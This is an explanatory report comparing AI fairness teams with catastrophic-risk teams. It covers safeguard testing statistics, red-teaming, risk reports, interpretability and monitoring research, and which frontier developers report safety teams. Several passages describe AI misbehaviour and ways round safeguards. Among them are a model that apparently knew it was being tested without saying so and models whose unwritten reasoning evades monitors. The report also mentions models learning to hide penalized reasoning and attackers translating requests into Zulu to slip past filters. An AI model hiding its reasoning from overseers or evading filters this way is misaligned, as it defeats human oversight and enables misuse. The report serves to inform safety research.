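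The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. For 300 trials, that gives 3 ÷ 300 = 1%, and at that rate a million attempts would produce 10,000 dangerous answers.

| Clean trials in a row | Highest rate the test still allows | Dangerous answers per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

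The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But 300 trials aren't enough to distinguish a perfect safeguard from one that fails once in a thousand attempts, since the weaker one would get through all 300 without a failure about 74% of the time.

The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one independent trial than to 300. Attackers keep trying until something works and then reuse it, so their questions aren't a random sample, and a safeguard with a very low average failure rate can still fail every time against one particular trick.

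For this reason, teams also use red-teaming, in which people or programs look for such tricks. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of having an internal method that would find as many ways past its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6. Staff compared an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September. The comparison covered the biological filters, and Anthropic assessed the result itself. The comparison shows only that the system did well compared with those participants, who may be less capable than a state's weapons programme.

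The link between thresholds and safeguards has become looser. Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and 11 other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute have called for Anthropic to reverse the change. GovAI's analysis is more sympathetic, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. Both views can be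 right, because Anthropic can be more honest about its constraints while also committing to less.

### Reporting

The last step is to write down the evidence and the conclusion. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each one, the company has to set out the threat models, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. Its leaders use the report to decide whether to go ahead.

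The August 2026 report makes such an argument about loss of control. It breaks the argument into a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without anyone noticing. Anthropic supports the second claim partly with its experience of earlier models and partly with experiments that used deliberately bad training. Because the claims are separate, critics can challenge them one at a time. However, the public version leaves out some of the evidence, because Anthropic can remove material for security or commercial reasons, though it has to disclose each removal.

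### The research behind the tests

Tests and filters deal with the model a company has now. Catastrophic-risk teams also do longer-term research, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee what a more capable model will do.

Alignment researchers train models to do what people intend, for instance by choosing the examples and rewards a model learns from. They also check whether the training worked, including in situations that training didn't cover, because a model can learn to behave well in the cases its trainers thought of and still behave badly elsewhere.

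Interpretability researchers try to understand a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which people can't interpret directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description captured more of the information in the activation.

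Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A tester reading only its answers would miss this. The method's training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so a description can be convincing but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

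Monitoring means watching models in use, partly to find dangerous users. Zhang and colleagues describe a system in which Claude follows each reply with a short assessment of whether the conversation was harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should look at it. With Claude Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It raised false alarms on 1% of the rest. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, which is why the urgency score matters. The 78% measures agreement with another AI system, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both of them missed. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

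Other monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself. The simplest way is to read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This works only if the model reasons in writing, and newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

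### How Anthropic divides the work

Anthropic spreads these jobs over at least four groups: alignment, the Frontier Red Team, interpretability and safeguards. The first two have their own pages, *Alignment* and *Frontier Red Team*. The interpretability team publishes its research in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and the safeguards group has a blog, where Zhang and colleagues' work appeared.

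| Group | Main job | Example of its work |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and test whether it stays that way | A report in October 2026 on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use |
| Interpretability | Understand how models work internally | Written descriptions of a model's activations |
| Frontier Red Team | Find the limits of what models can do now and anticipate what comes next | A service that looks for security holes in open-source software |
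| Safeguards | Detect and stop misuse | Claude's assessments of its own conversations |

Roughly speaking, the red team studies what a model could do, the alignment team studies what it tends to do, and the safeguards group studies what users are doing with it. The interpretability team provides tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The red team also turns technical findings into evidence for national security officials.

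At least two of the four groups work on more than catastrophic risk. The alignment team also designs the personality of the Claude product, and the safeguards group looks for any breach of Anthropic's usage rules, most of which don't concern mass harm. A count of the company's catastrophic-risk staff would therefore depend heavily on how much of each group it included.

Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction during 2026. For years it had mainly aimed to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. On December 3, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going well. Demand for quick answers had also grown, because after incidents like the break-ins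 during security tests, Anthropic needed to establish what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, and written reasoning was becoming a less reliable guide.

The team now prioritises catching bad intentions that a model doesn't state and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, alongside some basic research. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues. Two leading teams independently gave up on full explanation as their main goal, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the problem more than in either team.

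Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute object to relying on interpretability and on reading a model's reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". A monitor that detects a model planning sabotage is useful only if a person or another system can intervene before the damage is done. Anthropic already runs monitors that build on the translation tools, but Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

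## How the two kinds of team differ, and where they overlap

Fairness teams and catastrophic-risk teams both name a harm, choose a way to measure it, test a model and recommend changes. The table shows how typical teams of each kind differ.

| | Fairness team | Catastrophic-risk team |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | Members of particular groups, such as women who apply for a job | Potentially anyone, in large numbers at once |
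| Has the harm happened yet? | Usually, and often in the company's own records | Mostly not, apart from small versions |
| What counts as evidence | Outcomes for different groups, audits, complaints | Tests of what a model can do, attacks on its safeguards, trials with novices |
| A good result | A small gap between groups, with a reason for what remains | No dangerous ability, or safeguards that withstand a determined attacker |
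| Main laws | Anti-discrimination law; EU rules on high-risk uses such as hiring | California's SB 53; EU rules on systemic risk |
| Typical staff | Data scientists, social scientists, designers, policy specialists | Machine-learning researchers, security engineers, biologists |
| Where they publish | Two peer-reviewed conferences, FAccT and AIES; model cards | Preprints, company blogs, system cards, risk reports |

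A fairness team compares outcomes between groups. If a screening model rejects good applicants at the same high rate in every group, the team has no unequal treatment to report, even though the model serves everyone badly. A catastrophic-risk team is concerned with total harm, so an epidemic would be no less of a failure if it killed people in every group at the same rate.

The teams also tolerate different rates of failure. One extra mistake per thousand applicants is a small problem in a hiring model, but one dangerous answer per thousand requests could be far too many in a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen. Testers need thousands of trials without a dangerous answer to rule out a rate that high.

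A fairness team can show its managers that a gap between groups shrank, for example from ten percentage points to three. A catastrophic-risk team has a harder time demonstrating its value when the company sets budgets, because the absence of a catastrophe could mean either that the team succeeded or that the danger was never real.

The law also treats the two kinds of risk differently. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination after it happens. Laws on catastrophic risk depend more on duties that apply before any harm occurs, such as assessing what a model might do, because nobody can sue over an epidemic that hasn't happened.

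*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two research fields behind these teams to different origins. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worried about machines more capable than people. It became an engineering subject with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five research problems, including reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, now runs Anthropic, a frontier developer.

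The two kinds of team also publish differently. For their ethics papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took everything from two conferences. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints. Fairness papers have therefore been through outside review more often. Catastrophic-risk results tend to come out faster, which matters when a model is a few weeks from release, but sometimes only employees of the company that made the model have checked them.

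### Cases that don't fit neatly

Some serious harms may fall outside the work of both kinds of team, such as a chatbot encouraging a depressed teenager to self-harm. This may not be a fairness problem, because the chatbot may treat every group alike. California's definition of catastrophic risk probably wouldn't cover it either, even if the chatbot contributed to sixty deaths in separate conversations, because the law counts deaths from a single incident. Product safety teams usually handle such cases.

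Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, supports a definition of AI safety broad enough to include young people's mental health (Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*). The self-harm case is clearly a safety problem under that definition, but the definition doesn't settle which team should handle it. A company with only a fairness team and a catastrophic-risk team could miss it, though either team might still have reason to work on it. If the chatbot gives worse crisis advice in Spanish than in English, that is a fairness problem. If training has taught the model to agree with whatever users say, alignment researchers should want to know, because a more capable model with the same tendency could do more damage.

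Both kinds of team are concerned with safeguards that fail more often in less widely spoken languages. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in 10,000 in English and one in 100 in Zulu, and 99% of requests are in English and the rest in Zulu. The average failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about two in 10,000, so a manager who looks only at the average will see little wrong.

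The fairness team would object that the filter fails Zulu speakers a hundred times as often. The catastrophic-risk team would object that an attacker can translate a request into Zulu and translate the answer back, so the filter is only as strong as it is in its weakest language. Better training data in Zulu would help with both problems, but a cheaper fix might help with only one. For example, the company could make the chatbot refuse every question about viruses in Zulu, which would block the attacker but also deny a Zulu-speaking nurse help that an English-speaking nurse still gets.

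Safeguards have had side effects like this before. In 2021, Weidinger and co-authors noted that methods for reducing toxic language had biased models against marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote them and call for systematic studies of how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

Both teams also care about whose values a model follows. An alignment researcher typically asks whether the model reliably does what its developers intend, while a fairness researcher asks who chose those intentions. Suppose 70% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer blunt replies about religion and 30% prefer deferential ones. A model that learns to give whichever answer most raters prefer will always be blunt, so the minority never gets the reply it wanted. A fairness researcher could reasonably object to this result even though the training worked as designed.

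Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two research fields overlap most directly on this subject. Some researchers use a safety method, such as training a model on written principles, to work on the ethical question of which principles to choose. Others doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

A biased model for military targeting is harder to assign to one kind of team. Suppose the model marks people in drone footage as fighters, and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians in one ethnic group and 4% in another. A fairness team has the tools to find that gap, but closing it isn't enough, because a model that wrongly marks 2% of civilians in every group still marks 200 out of every 10,000 civilians as fighters.

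The deaths could reach the scale that catastrophic-risk teams worry about and still fall outside their remit. If an officer approves each strike, the case probably doesn't fit any kind of incident listed in California's law. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover it either, because the Act exempts systems that are solely for military use.

Kroll and colleagues' emphasis on whole systems fits the targeting case well, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. A model with a known error rate and an officer who follows the rules can still kill civilians if the officer has twenty seconds to check each target, and testing the model alone wouldn't reveal that danger. The decision to supply the model at all probably belongs to the governance office, which would need advice from both teams. It may have to decide without much data, because armies keep their data secret.

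### How separate the research fields are

Research papers give an indirect measure of how separately the two kinds of specialist work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 came from the ethics conferences and 1,780 dealt with safety. Each paper got two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement and one for integration. Engagement is how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high.

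Papers that score high on both engagement and integration are "bridging", and those that score low on both are "disengaged". A paper that scores high only on engagement is "confronting" the other field. One that scores high only on integration is "coexisting", meaning that it presents the two fields' concerns side by side without addressing their disagreements.

| | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Number of papers |
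|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | about 96% | about 95% | 3,373 |
| Coexisting | 1.36% | 2.71% | 72 |
| Bridging | 1.19% | 2.14% | 59 |
| Confronting | 1.48% | 0.34% | 32 |

The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable. Of the rest, 95.4% are disengaged. This is weak evidence of hostility, because most papers have no reason to discuss the other field. For example, a paper on a better method for finding errors in a loan model doesn't need to mention biological weapons.

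Among the remaining 163 papers, ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to challenge the other field, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume abilities that real systems often lack. Safety papers more often brought in ethical concerns, though frequently without discussing the arguments behind them.

Researchers in both fields doubt how much tests can prove. About three quarters of the 163 papers deal with the evidence behind safety claims, and the share is almost the same in each field. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't clearly define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model is truthful may be picking up something simpler, such as the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the two fields' largest opportunity to cooperate is in working out together what tests can establish.

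The two sides have much less contact in engineering work. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with robustness and resistance to attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. A company would need expertise in this area to repair the Zulu filter.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored the papers. To check its scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare categories and 100 random disengaged ones. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. They then read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores where they found the reasons convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore don't show whether people would independently reach the model's answers.

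The check on disengaged papers was also small. Even if all 100 were classified correctly, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, by the same arithmetic as for clean trials of a safeguard. That would mean about 100 missed papers, compared with the 163 counted, so the exact split into 72, 59 and 32 is uncertain. The main finding is more reliable, because more than 92% of papers would still be disengaged after reclassifying those 100.

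Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers, using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Contact between the fields also depended on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

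Other figures in the same study make the divide look narrower. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the routes, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than from a split between the fields. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, a real gap but far from complete separation. About half of the 4,564 authors had a record that mixed the two fields' keywords.

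Papers are only indirect evidence about company teams, because a fairness specialist and a weapons specialist can share a manager for years without writing anything together, and companies leave much of their teams' work unpublished. These studies are better evidence about the people companies recruit. Someone from one field probably has read little from the other and knows few people in it.

### Does catastrophic-risk work distract from present harms?

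Many people on the ethics side think that catastrophic-risk work does damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses the companies themselves of creating this distraction. Whereas tobacco firms defended their products by casting doubt on the evidence of harm, Kayser-Bril argues, AI executives talk about enormous future harms, which makes present ones look small and makes the executives look like the only people able to control the technology.

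Applied to teams, the argument is that catastrophic-risk work leaves less attention and money for people whom AI harms now. It assumes that attention and money are limited, that catastrophic-risk work draws on the same supply as fairness work, and that what it uses would otherwise have gone to those people.

Attention and money are limited in the short run, though over a few years a company can hire more safety engineers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply that concern about one risk can increase attention to others, but they concede that there may be some trade-offs. A team worried about present harms might prioritise cleaning biased and toxic text out of the training data, which a team worried about extinction might consider ineffective. Risto Uuk, one of the seven people who wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life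 Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, so the concession carries more weight than the defence.

Whether fairness work and catastrophic-risk work compete for money depends on who funds them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain that long-term risks receive outsized resources. One of their examples is $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. But fairness work lost that money only if the foundation would otherwise have spent it on fairness rather than on, say, malaria nets. Inside a company the two teams are more likely to compete, because they may need the same engineers, computing time and few days before a release. To show that one team grew at the other's expense, a critic would need the company's budgets, which are rarely public.

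Müller and Spielkamp also object to a style of reasoning, drawn from longtermism, that gives present harms almost no weight. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a trillion people could live in the future. Multiplying the two gives a million lives, more than almost any fairness project could claim. Anyone who accepts this reasoning will put extinction first nearly every time, regardless of the evidence about present harms such as biased hiring tools.

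The objection to that reasoning is a good one, but catastrophic-risk teams don't need the reasoning to justify their work. A 1% chance of an epidemic that kills ten million people now alive amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. The dispute is then about whether 1% is anywhere near right. Müller and Spielkamp have a strong point here, because estimates of unprecedented events come from expert opinion, not from counting past cases.

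Effects on public attention are easier to test than effects on budgets. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

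Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised those ratings slightly. People remained more worried about immediate harms even after reading about existential ones.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The experiments also measured only people's views after a handful of headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and company executives don't base their budgets on public surveys.

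*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) had argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. After the study appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic, said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the experiments came out, according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Narayanan added that advocates of AI safety and of AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts to influence policy, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

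The political record can be read either way. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The state has since passed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risk, so the example no longer suggests that lawmakers prioritise present harms, but it shows that they can legislate on both. Kayser-Bril cites the president of the European Commission, who repeated warnings about extinction in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the AI Act. This fits the distraction argument, but it also fits ordinary lobbying by companies that wanted lighter rules, and Kayser-Bril doesn't show which was responsible.

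So the distraction argument looks weak as a claim about public opinion and unproven as a claim about company staffing. It also assumes that people know which problem is the real one, and experts don't agree on that. In the survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. Even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by only 26.8% of them, ahead of the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

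### The complaint that "safety" means too much

Some people who worry about extinction make the opposite complaint, that using the word "safety" for lesser harms dilutes it. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans should have different names. He also guessed that bias researchers were widening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts", but Albergotti's article contains no evidence of this motive. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argued more mildly for precision, saying that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

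The broad use of "safety" makes companies harder to compare, since most of a firm's announced safety staff may be working on spam. After Google's Gemini produced images of America's founding fathers as Black in early 2024, Albergotti reported fears that conservatives would come to treat "AI safety" as another name for "woke AI". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this later happened, and that the Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety" made it harder to get people to listen to warnings about extinction. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, another LessWrong essay, gives a similar account and says this led to some rebranding as "AI security".

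Both essays argue from the politics of the time and don't measure the effect. Hoes and Gilardi's finding concerns whether talk of extinction reduces worry about present harms, so it doesn't settle the matter. A commenter on the first essay pointed out that the reverse could still be true.

People also disagree about who changed the meaning of "AI safety." Albergotti says that for most of the previous decade it was a colloquial term among a small group concerned with catastrophe. Nelson says that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams did the founding work with a broad meaning in mind, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow it. Albergotti and Nelson may be describing different communities, since the two fields had so little contact.

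### Joint teams or separate ones

The case for joint work starts with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that people should judge every effort to reduce harm from AI on its merits, without first deciding whether it counts as safety work. On that view, a company has no principled reason to keep its fairness and catastrophic-risk specialists apart.

More practically, Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly at the same time. A developer could then no longer improve one result by quietly worsening the other, as with the chatbot that refuses the Zulu-speaking nurse. They also think each field has tools the other needs. Interpretability research could help auditors understand why a model treats two groups differently, and methods for consulting the people a system affects could help alignment researchers decide whose values to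 use.

Kroll and colleagues also want a broader approach to safety, but they reject questions about risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially when those questions draw attention from the systems that people use now. A team that agreed with them might have trouble sharing an agenda with colleagues who study what next year's model might do.

Albergotti argues for keeping the two kinds of team separate. He suggests that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm would do its job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off staff and cut carbon emissions. Similarly, he thinks the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't also decide how ethnically diverse a chatbot's pictures are. The two jobs have few skills in common, and they need different working conditions, since a weapons team has to keep many of its findings secret while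 a fairness team does better work when it consults outsiders.

The British government has tried separating the two kinds of work by leaving bias out of the remit of its AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle said other programmes would handle bias, including a "fairness innovation challenge" that supported work on discrimination (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, was "deeply concerned" that the new remit explicitly left out bias, The Independent reported in *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

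Both men could be right. Separation does little harm if the other programme has the money and staff to do the job, but a great deal if the split exists mainly so that each side can assume the other is responsible. The UK government also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, whose work includes AI-made images of child sexual abuse, so even the narrower remit wasn't purely about mass harm. In a company, that work would normally fall under product safety.

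Another advantage of separate teams is that each can make its full case to executives when their aims conflict, whereas a joint team might compromise before the executives had heard both cases in full. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the company's filters, which a catastrophic-risk team has good reason to oppose. But publication also lets small firms and poorer countries use the model without depending on one company's prices and plans, which people concerned with fairness may value.

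The Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, brings together the company's Economic Research team, the Frontier Red Team, which tests models' most dangerous abilities, and Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI in the real world. Anthropic says the institute's staff include machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the number of staff at around 30. But none of the three groups is a fairness team by name, and Anthropic reports its tests for political bias under safeguards. The institute is therefore better evidence that catastrophic-risk and social researchers can share a unit than that a fairness team can join them.

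Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the two fields to work together on particular shared problems, but leave open whether the communities should unite, since independent groups may notice different things. This arrangement seems the most sensible for a large developer, which could keep two teams with their own specialists and make one person responsible for each problem that falls between them, such as the filter that fails in Zulu. A small company with three safety staff can't do this, and needs above all to decide which harms its own product could cause.

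## Which frontier developers report a safety team

The most direct evidence is the companies' own answers to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, which grades leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The questionnaire asks about safety teams, and the institute publishes the answers. The index's July 2026 edition covers nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai each named at least one team. Google DeepMind returned the questionnaire, but its entry for safety teams is blank in the published table, although its research shows that it has such teams. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral did not return the questionnaire.

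### What the question covers

The institute emailed its 35 questions on April 20, 2026 and stopped collecting evidence on June 3. The question about teams covers groups that focus mainly on technical safety research. Its examples include dangerous-capability evaluations, interpretability, scalable oversight (ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily check) and AI control (ways to limit the damage if a model works against its developer). Bias isn't among the examples, so a company could leave out its fairness team without misleading anyone, and the answers are evidence only about catastrophic-risk and product-safety teams.

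Companies are supposed to give each team's name, scope and number of technical staff, but the question begins "If your company has one or more teams" and has no box for "none". A blank could mean that the company has no team, that it preferred not to answer, or that its answer was lost before publication.

Companies can also benefit from naming a team. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, but reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− for safety frameworks and DeepSeek and Mistral an F, partly because they credited Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with dedicated safety teams. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it. A company's answer is still decent evidence that a team with that name exists, since employees could easily contradict an invented one, but it is much weaker evidence of the team's size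 or how its members spend their time.

### The four companies that named a team

OpenAI wrote that it has multiple teams, led by Johannes Heidecke (Safety Systems) and Mia Glaese (Alignment). It listed eight "subteams and projects": Preparedness (its work on catastrophic risks), two kinds of interpretability, automated alignment research, oversight and control, tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, and research on models that scheme or misreport their reasoning.

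The list mixes subteams with projects, so we can't tell from it how many teams there are. Preparedness is clearly a working team, since it compiled the evidence on safeguards for GPT-5 that OpenAI's internal advisory group reviewed before release. "Automating Alignment", however, could be a team of twenty or a short project for two people. OpenAI gave no staff numbers. Its answer is still more informative than the one it gave the Future of Life Institute in summer 2025, when it said only that it had multiple teams working on "safety, alignment, evaluations, trustworthiness and governance".

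OpenAI's publications help confirm that people there are doing safety work. In December 2025 the company started a blog for alignment research. In May 2026 it reported there that it had accidentally graded the reasoning that some released models write before answering, while training them. A model penalized for bad reasoning may learn to hide it. OpenAI fixed the grading and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company has little reason to invent its own mistake, so the post is good evidence that somebody at OpenAI looks for such mistakes.

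Anthropic named alignment science, interpretability, the Frontier Red Team, safeguards "and more". It linked to each group's pages but gave no staff numbers and didn't sort the groups into product safety and forward-looking research.

Meta named an "MSL Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team" and an "AI Security Team" but described neither. MSL is Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's most advanced models. The first name could describe one team or three. The ambiguity in the second name matters more, because an AI security team might stop people from misusing the model, or it might do ordinary corporate security, protecting Meta's computers from thieves.

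Meta's published work makes up for some of this. Its answer links to a safety and preparedness report for its model Muse Spark, which outsiders can read and criticise. Meta's April 2026 safety framework also makes a Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for risk assessments and for producing such reports. Meta therefore has a named group with an executive in charge, though the group's size is unknown.

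Z.ai was the only company to answer in the form the institute had asked for. It reported a Safety Center with "10+" technical staff and described the center's mission as immediate product safety, including preventing jailbreaks and building safety classifiers.

Z.ai's other answers describe work that goes beyond product safety. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it has formal rules for managing the risks of scheming, automated AI research and cyberattacks before it lets staff use a new model widely. It also reported analysing all internal use of its models for abnormal activity, including unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. If these answers are accurate, either the Safety Center or the engineers who build the models could be doing this work. Z.ai is best listed as naming a product-safety team and reporting some catastrophic-risk work, but not naming a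 team for that work.

Chinese law probably explains part of this pattern. Developers in China must file algorithm details with the authorities, complete security assessments before releasing a product to the public, and make their models refuse certain requests. According to the institute's summary of Chinese regulation, no binding national rule explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. A Chinese developer that staffed its safety work to satisfy the regulator would therefore build something much like the Safety Center.

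### Google DeepMind's missing answer

The blank beside Google DeepMind in the published table may be a layout error. In the row above, a layout error repeats Google DeepMind's answer about its Gemini models under OpenAI's name. But the institute's separate summary of each company's safety team, in the sheets it gave reviewers, has no entry for Google DeepMind either, so the company may not have answered.

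Google DeepMind gave no answer about whether it has a safety team, but its publications show that it does. In April 2025 the team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long report on how to prevent severe harm from AI that matches highly skilled adults. The report proposes defending against a model with bad aims by trying to train the model well and by building systems around it that would contain the damage if the training failed. The company's interpretability team announced a change of direction in December 2025. Google DeepMind researchers also mentor at MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research.

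Google DeepMind therefore counts as having a catastrophic-risk team, and the evidence is stronger than for Meta, even though Meta answered and Google DeepMind did not. Google DeepMind also has an AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how the company applies its safety framework. The council is a governance body and shouldn't count as a research team.

Research papers offer a similar check on the other companies. The Future of Life Institute keeps a list, started by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, of papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. For 2023 through May 2026, it includes 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 papers, or 90%.

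The paper count is better evidence that a company has a safety team than that it lacks one. A company can't publish forty papers without people whose job is to write them. But Z.ai has no papers on the list and at least ten people in its Safety Center, because a team that builds filters has little reason to publish research on extreme risks. So the lack of papers from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral makes it less likely that they have research teams, but is almost no evidence about their product safety.

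### The four companies that did not respond

Alibaba Cloud is the most likely of the four to have a dedicated team. Reviewers praised its "two-layered safety strategy", which involves a team working on Qwen, its family of AI models, and a security team for all of Alibaba. They counted this as a dedicated safety team when grading the company, but the evidence sheet they used lists Alibaba's safety team as "not applicable", and the index doesn't give either team's formal name, remit or size.

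Alibaba probably has a team that works on Qwen's safety. Alibaba's four papers show that some of its researchers work on severe risks, and reviewers found the company more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. It is unclear whether the team is made up of safety specialists, which would make it dedicated, or of the engineers who train Qwen and test it as they go.

xAI is the only company whose past answers can be set against its silence. In summer 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had two groups. One, which it called "AI Safety Engineer", had three full-time equivalents, who did forward-looking research as well as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers. The other, "Product Safety", had one. A single person isn't a team, so xAI had one small team at most, and its three members divided their time between research and the current product.

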